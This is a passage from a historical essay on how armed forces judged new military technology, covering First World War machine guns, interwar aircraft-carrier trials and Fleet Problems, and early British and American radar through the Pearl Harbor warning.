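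These replies concern the companies, so Baker-Carr might have had a different document in mind. But no one has produced one, and Haig wrote nearly the opposite of the famous remark in his minute. Haig's biographer Gary Sheffield also considers Baker-Carr a hostile witness, since Haig had opposed Baker-Carr's plan for the companies. Haig almost certainly did not make the remark. Even if he did, it would date from 1915, so it could not show what generals thought before the war.

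### From 3.5 guns per kilometer to 31.5

When the war began, the major armies had machine guns on a similar scale, according to Cornish. A German regiment had six guns for its three battalions, or two per battalion, the same as in Britain. But the German army kept all six in one company, so the regiment's commander could concentrate them where they would do most damage, while the British spread theirs out in pairs. The German guns were so effective that their enemies came to believe Germany had far more of them. Germany had been slow to adopt the machine gun, so its advantage in 1914 came more from organization than from an early start.

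All the armies had too few machine guns for the war that followed. On the Marne in 1914, the Germans had 3.5 per kilometer of front. In the same area in 1918, they had 31.5, nine times as many. Only part of that increase reflects a prewar mistake. Most planners had expected a short war of movement, but trenches gave machine gunners fixed positions and predictable targets. Many of the later guns were also light models that had not existed when the war began. Still, the increase is so large that even its supporters must have underestimated the machine gun, since McMahon had asked for only three times as many heavy guns.

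The popular image also overstates the machine gun's importance. Artillery caused most of the deaths in the war, and no figures exist for how many people machine guns killed.

In October 1915 the British army put its heavy machine guns under a new Machine Gun Corps, much as Lindsay, who had served under McMahon at Hythe, had proposed that June. Putting the specialists in one organization helped new methods spread faster. The most important was the machine gun barrage, which Raymond Brutinel, a Frenchman serving with the Canadians, did most to develop. Bullets fired at long range follow a curve and come down over an oval patch of ground. With accurate maps and careful calculation, crews firing grouped guns over their own advancing infantry could hit an area they could not see. Heavy guns could therefore support an attack from behind instead of going forward with it, as the Scots Guards' guns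 had at Modder River.

At High Wood on the Somme in August 1916, ten machine guns fired almost a million rounds in twelve hours. Each gun used as much ammunition as Nicholson's training allowance would have provided in 28 years. The Canadians used machine-gun barrages at Vimy Ridge in April 1917, and Applin planned one for the Battle of Messines that June.

Andrew McNaughton, who commanded the Canadian heavy artillery, thought that most of the bullets fired in machine gun barrages hit nothing. After a battle in 1918 he had an intelligence officer question German prisoners, and none from the counterattacking battalions had noticed the machine gun fire. But prisoners from Passchendaele in 1917 had described heavy losses among their reserves and said that ammunition columns could not get through. The barrages probably worked best when many troops had to cross the same ground.

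Haig was slow to see how useful machine guns could be in an attack. In December 1916 he still wrote that they were most valuable in defense. A year later he reported that their barrages had "taken a definite place" in covering an advance. By 1916 British platoons had Lewis guns that they could carry forward, much as McMahon, who was killed in November 1914, had wanted.

European armies did misjudge the machine gun, but the usual story is mostly wrong about how. By 1909 few senior British officers doubted that it worked or would matter. But they wanted too few guns, gave the crews too little practice, scattered the guns in pairs and expected little from them in an attack. The British case is therefore a poor example for advocates of military AI who want to show experts scoffing at a new weapon. It is a better precedent for a complaint some of them make about the Pentagon, that an armed force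 can praise and buy a technology without changing enough to use it well.

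## Could tests have shown what aircraft carriers would become?

By 1910, army officers could study the machine gun in two recent wars, but naval officers in the early 1920s had almost no combat evidence on whether aircraft could sink a battleship at sea, so they held trials. In the best-known trial, off Virginia in July 1921, bombers under Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the US Army sank the *Ostfriesland*, a German battleship that the United States had received after the First World War. Mitchell wanted a separate air service, and he used the sinking to argue that battleships were obsolete. A few admirals agreed. According to *Carrier Evolution V*, William Sims, who ran the Naval War College, wrote in March 1922 that "the battleship is dead".

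The navy's General Board did not think so. *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989) describes the Board as a permanent panel that advised the secretary of the navy but had no executive powers. In 1925 its members, seven admirals and a Marine Corps general, compared aircraft with battleships in a report to the president, which Time magazine summarized at length. They called the battleship "the element of ultimate force in the fleet". They also opposed a separate air service, so they had a stake in the answer, as Mitchell did. But much of their evidence was counts of hits and misses, which a reader can check.

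### Why bombers missed moving ships

The *Ostfriesland* had been an easy target. It lay at anchor with nobody aboard to shoot back or pump out water, and the bombers flew at only 1,200 to 2,000 feet. Even so, they dropped 69 bombs and scored 16 direct hits before it sank on the second day.

Moving ships were much harder to hit. American planes dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet on the old battleship *Iowa*, which was steaming under radio control, and hit her twice. In a similar trial, British planes dropped 114 bombs on the *Agamemnon* from 5,000 to 12,000 feet and missed every time. The true hit rate could still have been above zero. If each bomb had a 2.6 percent chance of hitting, all 114 would miss in about one in twenty such trials. But the hit rate against the *Iowa* was also very low, at 2.5 percent, even though no one was firing at the American planes.

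The Board explained the misses as an aiming problem. A bomb dropped from 12,000 feet takes 28 seconds to fall, and in that time a ship at 21 knots travels almost 1,000 feet. The bombardier can aim ahead of a ship that holds its course, but he can't correct for a turn that begins after he releases the bomb. A ship that turned steadily through only 20 degrees during the fall would be about 170 feet to one side of its expected position, well over its own width. The bombsights of the day added to the error. From that height, an error of half a degree put the bomb about 100 feet off.

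Flying lower did not seem to help, because it brought the planes within range of anti-aircraft guns and the bombs then struck too slowly to pierce a modern armored deck. The Board reported that naval gunners had scored at least one hit in 75 percent of their trials against cloth sleeves towed by planes at 4,500 feet. In September 1928, a writer in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society, called such trials "artificial in the extreme". A plane towing a sleeve flies slowly and can hardly maneuver, and the gunners have a single target and plenty of warning. These trials favored the ships about as heavily as the *Ostfriesland* trial had favored the bombers.

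The Board's doubt about level bombing, in which planes drop their bombs while flying straight and level, held up well in the Second World War. A year after Pearl Harbor, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1942) thought carriers would win the war but still judged high-altitude level bombing by big land-based planes ineffective against a fleet with its own aircraft. *AAA Umbrella vs Rain of Bombs*, from Navy General Board, a naval history website unrelated to the original Board, reports that 16 percent of the bombs Japanese carrier planes dropped in level bombing hit the stationary battleships at Pearl Harbor. It puts the hit rate close to zero against ships maneuvering at sea.

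### What dive bombing changed

Navy pilots got around the aiming problem by shortening the bomb's fall. A dive bomber descends steeply toward the ship while the pilot corrects the aim, then releases its bomb at low altitude. If the pilot releases the bomb at 2,000 feet while descending at 350 feet per second, it lands in less than five seconds, and a 21-knot ship moves about 170 feet before impact instead of almost 1,000.

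In prewar exercises, American dive bombers hit maneuvering targets about 20 percent of the time on average, according to Wildenberg's *Midway* (2005). Mitchell's bombers had done only slightly better against a ship at anchor. If each of a squadron's 18 planes drops one bomb with a 20 percent chance of hitting, the squadron has a 98 percent chance of at least one hit. At the *Iowa* rate, the chance would be 37 percent.

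The method also needed better aircraft. In a 1932 exercise, the navy's fighters and scout planes each carried two 116-pound bombs, which would have done little damage to a large warship. Ten years later the Dauntless scout bomber, with a 1,000-horsepower engine, could carry a 1,000-pound bomb. A bomb that size could wreck a carrier, because carriers had thin flight decks and often had fueled and armed planes aboard. Battleships were still hard to sink from above because they had inches of hardened steel over their vital parts.

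A torpedo avoided the armored deck by striking below the waterline, but American aviators thought torpedo planes inefficient because the warhead was small for the weapon's weight and the plane had to approach low and slowly. Their confidence in bombs came partly from a 1924 trial in which the navy set off large bombs and torpedoes around the unfinished battleship *Washington*. The aviators concluded that a heavy bomb exploding close alongside did as much damage as a torpedo, while the Board concluded that neither did very much, since the ship survived three bombs and two torpedo explosions and stayed afloat for four days until gunfire sank her. Japanese aviators put more faith in torpedoes and used them to do much of the damage to the American battleships at Pearl Harbor.

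The Board's arithmetic was correct, but it applied to only one way of dropping a bomb. The Board's conclusion depended on the 28 seconds, and it had no evidence that pilots would never find a way to reduce them.

### A navy that doubted carriers and built them

Six years earlier, in 1919, the same Board had declared that aircraft had become "an essential arm of the fleet" and that the navy must improve them immediately (Mayer, 2019, *Incubate Innovation*). This was consistent with its later view, because it considered aircraft essential as helpers that could scout for the fleet and tell gunners where their shells had landed.

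In 1919 Congress agreed to convert a coal ship into the navy's first carrier, the *Langley*, which entered service in 1922. It was slow and small, and the navy intended it to be "no more than an experiment". In 1921 the navy created a Bureau of Aeronautics under Rear Admiral William Moffett, who was skilled at politics. Moffett told Congress mainly how aircraft could help battleships and mentioned carrier raids as a secondary use. Some historians think he was hiding his real ambitions to avoid alarming the battleship admirals.

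A 1922 treaty then made the experiment cheaper. The main naval powers agreed at Washington to limit their battleships, so the United States could not finish its half-built battle cruisers as designed. The treaty let the navy turn two of them into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which joined the fleet in late 1927. Without the treaty, the navy might well have spent the money on more big-gun ships. By 1928 more than a seventh of the navy's spending went to aviation, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. This was a much larger hedge than a single experimental unit, though the battleship remained the center of the fleet.

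The *Langley* proved worth the investment because her crew changed how they worked. Captain Joseph Reeves, an expert on battleship gunnery, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in October 1925 and found that the *Langley* had never had more than six planes in the air at once. Her crew had copied a British procedure in which each plane went down to the hangar by elevator before the next could land. Under Reeves they began parking planes at the front of the deck after landing, behind a barrier that would stop any plane that failed to brake. Each deckhand specialized in one job and wore a colored jersey to show which. By February 1926 the ship could keep 16 planes in the air, and a year later 22. In April 1928 she sailed for Hawaii with 42 aboard.

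The *Langley*'s hull and engines had not changed much. An official who inspected her in the summer of 1925 would have seen a ship that could fly six planes, and might have thought this was the limit for any carrier. A trial of a new device also tests the methods people use with it, and these can improve much faster than the device. The official could not have known that a sevenfold improvement was possible until someone tried for it, and some of the *Langley*'s own officers thought Reeves's changes were dangerous.

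Reeves had come from the Naval War College, where officers played out battles on a game board with model fleets. As head of its Tactics Department, he had learned how important it would be to control the air over a naval battle. Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, credits the college's games with producing a doctrine for carriers before the navy had an operational one. Games are inexpensive and let officers command ships that do not exist, but they depend on the rules someone writes for them. The *AAA Umbrella* article holds that American games and exercises treated carriers as no easier to destroy with bombs than battleships, an assumption that proved badly wrong.

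### The mock raids on Panama and Pearl Harbor

The navy could test some of these ideas at sea in its Fleet Problems, large exercises in which umpires decided which ships had been sunk. In Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, a Black force tried to disable the Panama Canal and a Blue force defended it. Reeves, by then an admiral, took the *Saratoga* away from the battleships with a single cruiser and sped toward the canal by an indirect route. At dawn on 26 January, his planes took off about 140 miles from its southern entrance. They surprised the defenders, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed two sets of locks. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* counts 70 planes in the attack, while Wildenberg and Mayer count 83.

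The carriers did much worse at staying afloat. Blue battleships found the *Saratoga* in fog soon after the launch and "sank" her, and a submarine then "sank" her again. The day before, Black battleships had emerged from a squall and caught the Blue carrier *Lexington* at close range. The umpires ruled her only damaged because they wanted to keep her in the exercise. The exercise gave good evidence for two different views of the risk. Admiral Henry Wiley, the fleet's commander, worried afterward about the danger to the carriers, while Admiral William Pratt, who had led the Black force, thought the canal was worth losing a carrier for.

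In a 1930 exercise, one side lost both its carriers in twenty minutes, and observers concluded that a carrier's best chance was to strike first, according to a U.S. Naval Institute blog post. The 1928 article had already argued that the only reliable way to stop an enemy's planes was to destroy the decks they flew from. In 1933, Commander Hugh Douglas told a War College audience that a few dive bombers might have a great effect if they caught an enemy carrier with planes on its deck.

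The most famous of these exercises was a mock raid on Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies, on 7 February 1932. Writers disagree about which exercise it belonged to. Marcus Jones's *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (2026) places it in Fleet Problem XIII and credits the *Lexington* alone. The US Army War College's War Room (2026) says Fleet Problem XIII took place at the same time as the army and navy's Grand Joint Exercise No. 4. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who led the raid, settled the point in his report that month, the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932). The raid was part of the joint exercise, as the title indicates, and both carriers took part.

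Yarnell launched 150 planes before dawn from forty miles off the island, in rough seas, and all of them returned. They attacked airfields, barracks and supply depots, not battleships, so the raid resembled the 1941 attack less than people often suppose. Some of the planes his pilots machine-gunned on the ground turned out to be dummies.

Yarnell wrote that such an exercise could test timing, movement and endurance, but that "damage to targets is not demonstrated". He thought the raid would have ruined the main airfield's hangars and workshops, and noted that his estimates often differed radically from the umpires' rulings. By the evening of 10 February, after two more raids, the umpires had ruled that he had 52 of about 170 planes left and that the *Saratoga*'s flight deck was out of action. No one could tell whether he or the umpires were right, because the exercise used no live bombs.

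He also wrote that carriers existed mainly to fight at sea, and he doubted that any country would ever own enough of them to risk them against shore defenses when it had other means. Less than ten years later, Japan sent six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor. He had more direct experience of such a raid than any other officer and had seen that it could work, but he still doubted that a sensible navy would try it. His doubt rested on how many carriers countries would own, which no exercise could predict.

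### Careers and carriers in three navies

Britain, Japan and the United States had access to much the same aircraft technology between the wars but got different results from it. The table shows where each stood as the Second World War began.

| Navy | Who controlled its aircraft | What limited planes per carrier | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Navy | Flight deck | Large air groups with many scout bombers | Poor coordination between carriers |
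| Japan | Navy | Hangar | Massed strikes from several carriers | Few scout planes and a slow supply of new pilots |
| Britain | Air force, until the late 1930s | Hangar | Longest experience | Few and outdated aircraft |

Britain led the way in carriers with the *Argus*, but in April 1918 it had created the Royal Air Force and given it the navy's aircraft. For most of the next two decades the navy built the carriers while the air force bought their planes, and the air force gave priority to bombers and the defense of Britain. Many of the navy's experienced aviators had moved to the air force, so few officers who understood flying rose to senior positions in the fleet. Divided control was probably not the only reason Britain lost its lead. Britain expected to fight partly near land, where its carriers would face many land-based planes, and it had less reason than the Pacific powers to want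 big air groups. Even so, 21 old-fashioned British biplanes from one carrier disabled three Italian battleships at Taranto in November 1940.

Japan learned from Britain and at first repeated a British mistake. Its first two large carriers had several flight decks stacked one above another, which worked so badly that the navy rebuilt both ships in the 1930s. Wildenberg thinks the stacked decks took up time that Japan could have used to work out better ways of handling planes. Japan never adopted the American deck park, and its carriers went to war with an average of 63 planes each, compared with 72 on American carriers. But its aviators had learned the value of large numbers of planes from fighting in China. In April 1941 Japan grouped its carriers into a single force, the First Air Fleet, which could launch far larger strikes than any American commander could then organize.

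The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen, whose book *Winning the Next War* Wildenberg draws on, explains such differences mainly through officers' careers. He argues that armed forces innovate in peacetime when respected senior officers open a path to high rank for younger officers who practice the new way of fighting. Without such a path, ambitious officers avoid the new specialty, and those who choose it never gain the authority to change anything. Good test results then have little effect, because nobody in charge has a reason to act on them.

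American naval aviators had such a path. Moffett's bureau worked to make aviation an attractive career, and Mayer quotes a historian who says that any senior officer who wanted to command a carrier had to be a pilot. The rule was slightly looser, since Reeves had qualified only as an observer. But it gave middle-aged captains a strong reason to learn about flying and young pilots the prospect of commanding large ships. Ernest King, who led the navy during the war, earned his wings at 48.

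Promotion paths can't explain everything, because Japan also had capable naval aviators and a large carrier force. But they do explain why a navy might need twenty years to absorb what its tests had shown, since a lieutenant in 1925 would not become an admiral until the 1940s. They also give some importance to Dotterrer's report that US Army officers who study AI are less likely than others to be promoted.

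Rosen distinguishes tactical innovations from major ones, which change how a force expects to win a campaign. Wildenberg uses this distinction to argue that Japan's massed carriers were a brilliant innovation, but only a tactical one. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who sent them to Pearl Harbor, still planned to win the war in a decisive battle between battleships.

### What the navy still had to learn in 1942

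The attack on Pearl Harbor put most of the Pacific Fleet's battleships out of action and left its carriers unharmed. Thomas Hone (2013), in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, rejects as a myth the usual story that the navy then simply replaced battleships with carriers. He says the doctrine of December 1941 did not make such a straightforward substitution possible. Wildenberg is more generous to the prewar navy and writes that "all the pieces were in place" for carrier task forces with their own escorts and oilers.

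The Battle of Midway in June 1942 supports both views. Three American carriers faced four Japanese ones. Thanks to the deck park, the Americans had nearly as many planes, about 216 against 252 if every ship carried its standard number. They also had dive bombers that doubled as scouts, while Japanese commanders relied on a few floatplanes to search and found the American carriers too late. On the morning of 4 June, dive bombers from the *Enterprise* and *Yorktown* set three Japanese carriers on fire within minutes. Crews were fueling and arming planes that filled the ships' hangars, much as Douglas had imagined in 1933. About 27.5 percent of the bombs hit, compared with 20 percent in the prewar exercises, so peacetime tests had been a good guide to bombing accuracy.

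The exercises had been a poor guide to combining attacks by different kinds of planes. In exercises at short range, the planes had circled the ship until all were ready and then left together. At Midway the targets were much farther away, and planes with different speeds and ranges could not stay in formation. The torpedo squadrons arrived without enough fighter protection and lost nearly all their planes. The *Hornet*'s dive bombers never found the enemy. The dive bombers from the other two carriers arrived at the same moment by luck; otherwise, the Japanese might have had time to launch their own strike.

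The fighting around Guadalcanal later that year exposed more problems. According to Jones, American carriers fought singly or in loose pairs, without standard formations or a common plan for defense, and the officers who directed fighters toward incoming raids often did so ineffectively. A submarine sank the *Wasp* in September. At the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands in October, Japanese planes fatally damaged the *Hornet* and badly damaged the *Enterprise*. Although the navy had by then been flying planes from ships for twenty years, the *Enterprise*'s captain, Osborne Hardison, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

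Officers in the Pacific did most of the early work of finding one. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman proposed putting several carriers in a tight group so they could share escorts and fighters and coordinate their launches. King's staff circulated bulletins on the 1942 battles in March 1943. That summer the Pacific Fleet issued common instructions that let a commander move a carrier from one group to another without retraining its crew. By early 1944 the navy had Task Force 58, in which several such groups operated together, using shipboard radar and trained fighter directors. Its fighters swept the sky at dawn, and successive waves of bombers kept a target under attack through the day.

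Some of this could have been learned sooner. In 1939 King assembled four carriers for an exercise and concluded that they should fight together, but he also warned in his guidance that year against using carriers for sustained strikes. Much of the rest could not have been learned from any peacetime test. Task Force 58 had fifteen carriers at the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, about twice as many as the whole navy had before Pearl Harbor. Yarnell had complained in 1932 that most exercises ended after a single flight and were "apt to be most misleading" about longer operations.

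Carrier enthusiasts did not foresee this result either. The 1928 article rightly stressed striking first, but it also called the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* an excellent example of how not to build carriers and predicted that no navy would ever build such large ones again. Isegoria's *The phenomenal shift in tactics during World War II* (2026) quotes the textbook *Fleet Tactics and Naval Operations*, according to which even the "airpower zealots" were too conservative, because they expected too much from high-altitude bombers and too little from fleets of carriers.

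### Was the battleship really finished?

James FitzSimonds, a retired navy captain who teaches at the Naval War College, thinks historians have exaggerated the carrier's triumph. *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (The Diplomat, 2020) summarizes his argument that carrier planes could not reliably sink or even damage battleships that were at sea or well guarded in port. He says they sank very few without help, and only in 1944 and 1945, when the United States had an enormous advantage. He concludes that battleships stayed central to naval power in the Pacific and that admirals on both sides could have used them more boldly.

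Several well-known events fit this argument better than one might expect. The planes that sank two British capital ships off Malaya in December 1941 flew from land bases, not carriers. At Pearl Harbor, the battleships were stationary and their crews unprepared. Battleships played no part at Midway. Chester Nimitz left seven behind because they would have slowed his carriers, and Yamamoto kept his far to the rear. The battle is therefore evidence of what the admirals believed about battleships, not of how the ships would have performed. Rountree (2023), in *The Final Countdown*, also attributes the American success to using battleships and carriers together.

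The Diplomat replies that a carrier did not have to sink a battleship to defeat it. Air attacks could slow or cripple a ship and leave it for submarines or other warships to finish. Battleships could seldom get close enough to sink a carrier. Two German battleships did catch and sink the British carrier *Glorious* off Norway in 1940, and off the Philippine island of Samar in October 1944, a Japanese force with four battleships surprised a group of small American escort carriers and sank one with gunfire. But the Japanese failed to break through a weak screen of destroyers, partly because American planes attacked them constantly, as the Center for Security Policy Studies recounts.

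The U.S. Naval Institute's *Battleship Paid Dividends* (1946) defended the roughly $1 billion spent on ten new battleships, yet conceded that even in the Pacific the battleship "was not the weapon of decision". Navies soon stopped building battleships, and the United States went from 25 at the end of the war to four by the early 1960s. These decisions also reflected peacetime budgets and the lack of any rival battle fleet, so they are weaker evidence about what battleships could have done in 1942.

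FitzSimonds argues persuasively that battleships were hard to sink from the air, and the General Board was largely right about that. But the Board also took this to mean that battleships would continue to decide wars at sea. The 1928 article had already explained why that didn't follow. A battleship's guns could reach about 30,000 yards and a carrier's planes about 200,000, so a fleet with carriers could attack everything the enemy had besides battleships, including its carriers, long before the battleships came within gun range.

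## Was it radar that mattered, or the system built around it?

The US Navy improved its carriers, aircraft and methods together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Radar allows a better comparison because the United States, Britain and Germany all had working sets by 1939. Some forces used them to win battles, while others received a clear warning from them and did nothing.

### How radar finds an aircraft

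A radar transmitter sends a short pulse of radio waves. If the pulse hits an aircraft, a faint echo comes back. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 186,000 miles a second, so the delay shows how far away the aircraft is. An echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from 93 miles away, because the pulse travels there and back. Early operators measured the delay on a screen where a moving dot jumped once for the outgoing pulse and again for the echo.

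Britain's first radar stations measured distance more accurately than direction. They sent radio waves over a wide area and estimated an aircraft's direction by comparing the signals that reached different receiving aerials. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), their distances were accurate to within a mile or two, but errors in direction could put an aircraft up to 20 miles from its true position.

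The answer was to use distances from two stations and ignore the directions. If an aircraft is 50 miles from one station and 60 miles from its neighbor, it must be where a 50-mile circle around the first crosses a 60-mile circle around the second. (The circles cross twice, but for coastal stations one crossing is usually inland.) So even locating an aircraft took two stations and someone to combine their reports.

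### Two discoveries and little money in Washington

In September 1922, two US Navy radio researchers, Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, were testing a high-frequency signal across the Potomac River when it began to fade in and out as a wooden steamer, the *Dorchester*, passed. Within days, Taylor wrote to the navy's Bureau of Engineering and suggested that destroyers spaced miles apart could use the effect to detect an enemy ship passing between them in fog or darkness (Allison, *New Eye for the Navy*, 1981). The bureau did not reply, and the two men dropped the idea.

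In June 1930, Young and Lawrence Hyland, a colleague at the new Naval Research Laboratory, noticed that aircraft had a similar effect. This time the bureau authorized a project, in January 1931, but provided no money for new staff, and no one worked on the problem full time. That November the laboratory's director, Captain Edgar Oberlin, complained to the secretary of the navy that it had been "impossible to secure bureau support".

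The laboratory had technical problems as well as too little money. The early equipment sent out continuous waves and detected interference between the direct signal and the reflected one. It worked only when the transmitter and receiver were far apart, so no ship could carry it. The laboratory switched to pulses in 1934. In the first test, that December, the engineer Robert Page got a muddled echo from a plane close enough to detect more easily by eye or ear. In 1935 support ran so low that Page charged his new receiver to a communications project, and it sat half built in the workshop for two months.

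Taylor appealed directly to Congress, which gave the laboratory an extra $100,000 for research. The laboratory ranked radar only ninth among the projects that should share the money, and the bureau moved it up to third. Page got a full-time assistant in November 1935, and by May 1936 the two men could detect a plane 17 miles away. Five years of written reports had achieved much less than the demonstration that officers from the bureau watched on 10 June. Within two days, the bureau gave the work "the highest possible priority".

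### The Daventry test

Britain started later but moved faster. In late 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee under Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College in London, to study whether recent science could improve defense against bombers. Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, sent the ministry a proposal in February 1935. According to UKSSDC's *1935*, he combined two methods his colleagues already used, one for measuring the distance to layers of the upper atmosphere and one for finding the direction of thunderstorms.

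Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* reports that officials immediately proposed a £10,000 grant, conditional on a successful demonstration. On 26 February, two weeks after Watson-Watt drafted his memo, a bomber flew past a BBC transmitter near Daventry in central England. A receiver in a nearby field detected it at an estimated eight miles.

The test added little to science. By July 1932 the American laboratory had already detected planes nearly 50 miles from its transmitter under special conditions. Radar Pages' *Oral History* questions the need for the experiment when the physics was well known, and suggests that it may have been meant to convince whoever controlled the money. The Treasury approved £12,300 for the first year, so if that was the purpose, the test succeeded.

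| | US Navy | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First detection of an aircraft | June 1930 | February 1935 |
| Staff in 1936 | Two engineers on the main project | Budget for 10 scientific officers and some 26 assistants |
| Early range with pulses | 17 miles (May 1936) | 39 miles (July 1935) |
| First regular use | About 1940 | 1938, with five coastal stations |

Britain also had an easier engineering problem. It wanted warning of raids on its cities, and a coastal station could have masts hundreds of feet high. The US Navy needed a set that would fit on a ship and survive the vibration. The American delay came partly from this harder task and partly from a bureau that saw radio as a means of communication. Unlike the Royal Air Force (RAF), the bureau had no office ready to use a device that detected aircraft.

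### An air defense that needed earlier warning

After German bombers raided London in 1917, Britain put guns, fighters and ground observers under one commander and linked them by telephone. The RAF rebuilt this system in the 1920s. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* reports how it performed in exercises, years before Britain had radar. In 1927 the defenders intercepted half the raids. In 1928 only nine of 57 daytime raids got past them. In 1931 fighters that waited on the ground until controllers sent them up intercepted 83 percent of day raids on London and 46 percent of night raids.

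An interception in an exercise means only that fighters met the bombers, and many of the bombers might still have reached London in a real war. But the figures show that the RAF could already collect reports, plot them and direct fighters by radio. It was about to lose that ability because bombers were getting faster. The fighters' patrol zone began 35 miles inland, to give them time to climb after observers on the coast raised the alarm. A bomber flying at 100 miles an hour takes 21 minutes to fly that far, but at 200 miles an hour it takes less than 11. By 1933 Air Marshal Robert Brooke-Popham, who commanded the air defenses, was warning that the observers could no longer give enough notice.

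Before radar, the RAF had built concrete "acoustic mirrors" 200 feet long to detect bombers by the sound of their engines, but they had only limited success in the 1933 exercise. Radar worked much better. Even its 39-mile range in July 1935 would have given the defenders almost 12 more minutes against a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour. The RAF had already spent more than a decade learning how to act on warnings, so radar added a new sensor to an existing organization.

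### From the coast to the cockpit

By 1940 a report of a German raid passed through five stages:

1. Operators at a coastal radar station estimated the raid's distance, direction, height and size, and telephoned the figures to Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, near London.
2. In the *filter room* there, staff compared reports from neighboring stations, fixed the raid's position and turned conflicting plots into a single track.
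3. Tellers read the track by telephone to operations rooms at several levels of command, where plotters moved markers across a map table. Once the raiders had crossed the coast, members of the Observer Corps followed them by eye and ear.
4. A regional headquarters, called a group, chose which sectors would respond. A controller in each sector sent up fighters, tracked them by their radio signals and told the pilots which way to fly.
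5. The pilots searched the last few miles by eye.

Tizard saw early that the fourth stage might fail. In 1936 he persuaded the RAF to begin trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, though Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system* reports strong resistance from senior officers. A bomber flying at 180 miles an hour moves three miles every minute, so the controller has to send the fighter to where the bomber will be rather than to its last reported position. If both planes fly at the same speed, they will meet at the top of an isosceles triangle whose base is the line between them. If the bomber turns, the controller has to work out a new course within seconds.

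The trials lasted up to two years. A scientist, B. G. Dickins, worked out how to turn radar tracks into courses for the fighters, but the station commander, Wing Commander E. O. Grenfell, found that a practiced controller could judge the course by eye. Pilots also had to get used to taking directions from someone on the ground. The Air Ministry later credited these experiments with the technique "that won the Battle of Britain". According to Purbeck Radar, they also convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day, though he worried about raids at night.

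The filter room needed just as much work. Scientists at Bawdsey, the radar research station on the Suffolk coast, found that RAF operators with six months' practice read the screens better than they did. Height was a persistent problem. In one early interception, the stations reported conflicting heights for a German Dornier bomber, including at least one of 5,000 feet. A scientist in the filter room settled on 18,000, and fighters found the bomber there. The first filterers were noncommissioned officers, who lacked the authority to overrule a station, so in 1940 the RAF began to use commissioned officers. Its selection center wrongly expected stockbrokers to be ideal for the job.

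In the summer of 1940, mass raids sometimes produced more reports than the system could handle. Researchers timed the operators, tellers and plotters to find the weakest links, and recommended dividing the filtering among several regional rooms. More or better radar sets would only have added to the overload.

Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* estimates that the coastal chain at least tripled the effective strength of the fighter force by letting fighters stay on the ground until they were needed. The reasoning is sound, because if a fighter can patrol for one hour and then needs two to fly home, refuel and return, it takes three fighters to keep one on patrol. But the RAF was already holding fighters on the ground in its exercises of the 1920s and 1930s. Faster bombers were about to make this unworkable, and Brooke-Popham had been considering standing patrols instead, but radar allowed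 the RAF to continue it. If either the radar chain or the control system had been missing, Britain would probably have needed a far larger air force.

### Did civilians force the change?

The political scientist Barry Posen argues that armed forces prefer to attack and that civilians have to impose defensive methods on them. In his account, British politicians pushed a reluctant RAF, which favored bombers, into air defense from 1934, with help from an outsider, Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command. Before then, Posen writes, "almost nothing of any use had been done".

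The exercise results contradict that last claim. Stephen Peter Rosen replies that air defense had evolved with the RAF leadership's support since 1923. The historian John Ferris calls the Battle of Britain a walkover because the RAF had prepared so well. Alexander, an RAF officer, largely agrees with them. He points out that in October 1934, before Tizard's committee existed, Tizard visited Brooke-Popham's headquarters to discuss electrical methods of early warning. The committee also held its second meeting there, five days before the Daventry test.

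Posen's argument is better supported on money and numbers. In 1934 Edward Ellington, the head of the RAF, wrote that he would "not agree to any increase of forces allocated to the Defence" until the service had all the squadrons it had already planned. He thought 17 fighter squadrons were enough, but the cabinet, led on this issue by Neville Chamberlain, approved a plan with 28. In 1937 another civilian review gave fighters priority over heavy bombers, mainly because fighters cost less. So politicians made the fighter force larger than the RAF's chiefs wanted, while officers and scientists had developed the methods that made it effective.

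Civilians also disagreed with one another. In August 1934 Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, called for a committee that would answer to the government's main defense council rather than the Air Ministry, which he accused of stifling good ideas. The ministry set up Tizard's committee instead. Lindemann joined it in 1935 with Churchill's support and wanted it to give more attention to infrared detection and to small mines hung from parachutes in the bombers' path. The arguments became so bitter that two members resigned in 1936, and the air minister re-formed the committee without Lindemann. Lindemann did not deny that radar worked, but he wanted to spread the effort over more ideas. That is often sensible, but Tizard had already found the right idea and had little time.

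### Good radar and bad results

Germany's radar was better than Britain's in some respects. The blog post *British radar its not what youve got* (2015) says that Germany's Freya sets were superior but more complex, and that only eight were working when the war began, with large gaps between them. Britain had a complete chain. But Germany expected to be the attacker in 1939 and had less need for warning, which weakens this comparison as evidence for the importance of the system.

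The German air force also misjudged the British system. It knew what the masts on the English coast were for, and its bombers attacked them at first. But Hermann Göring, its commander, decided the raids were ineffective and turned to bombing cities, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*.

The American failure at Pearl Harbor is a clearer test, because the radar worked. Just after seven in the morning on 7 December 1941, about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, two army privates at the Opana station, on the northern tip of Oahu, saw the largest echo they had ever seen, more than 130 miles out. They telephoned the army's information center, but most of its staff had just left for breakfast, and no one there had the job of telling friendly planes from hostile ones. The lieutenant on duty was new to the work and knew that American bombers were due from California, so he told the privates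 not to worry about it.

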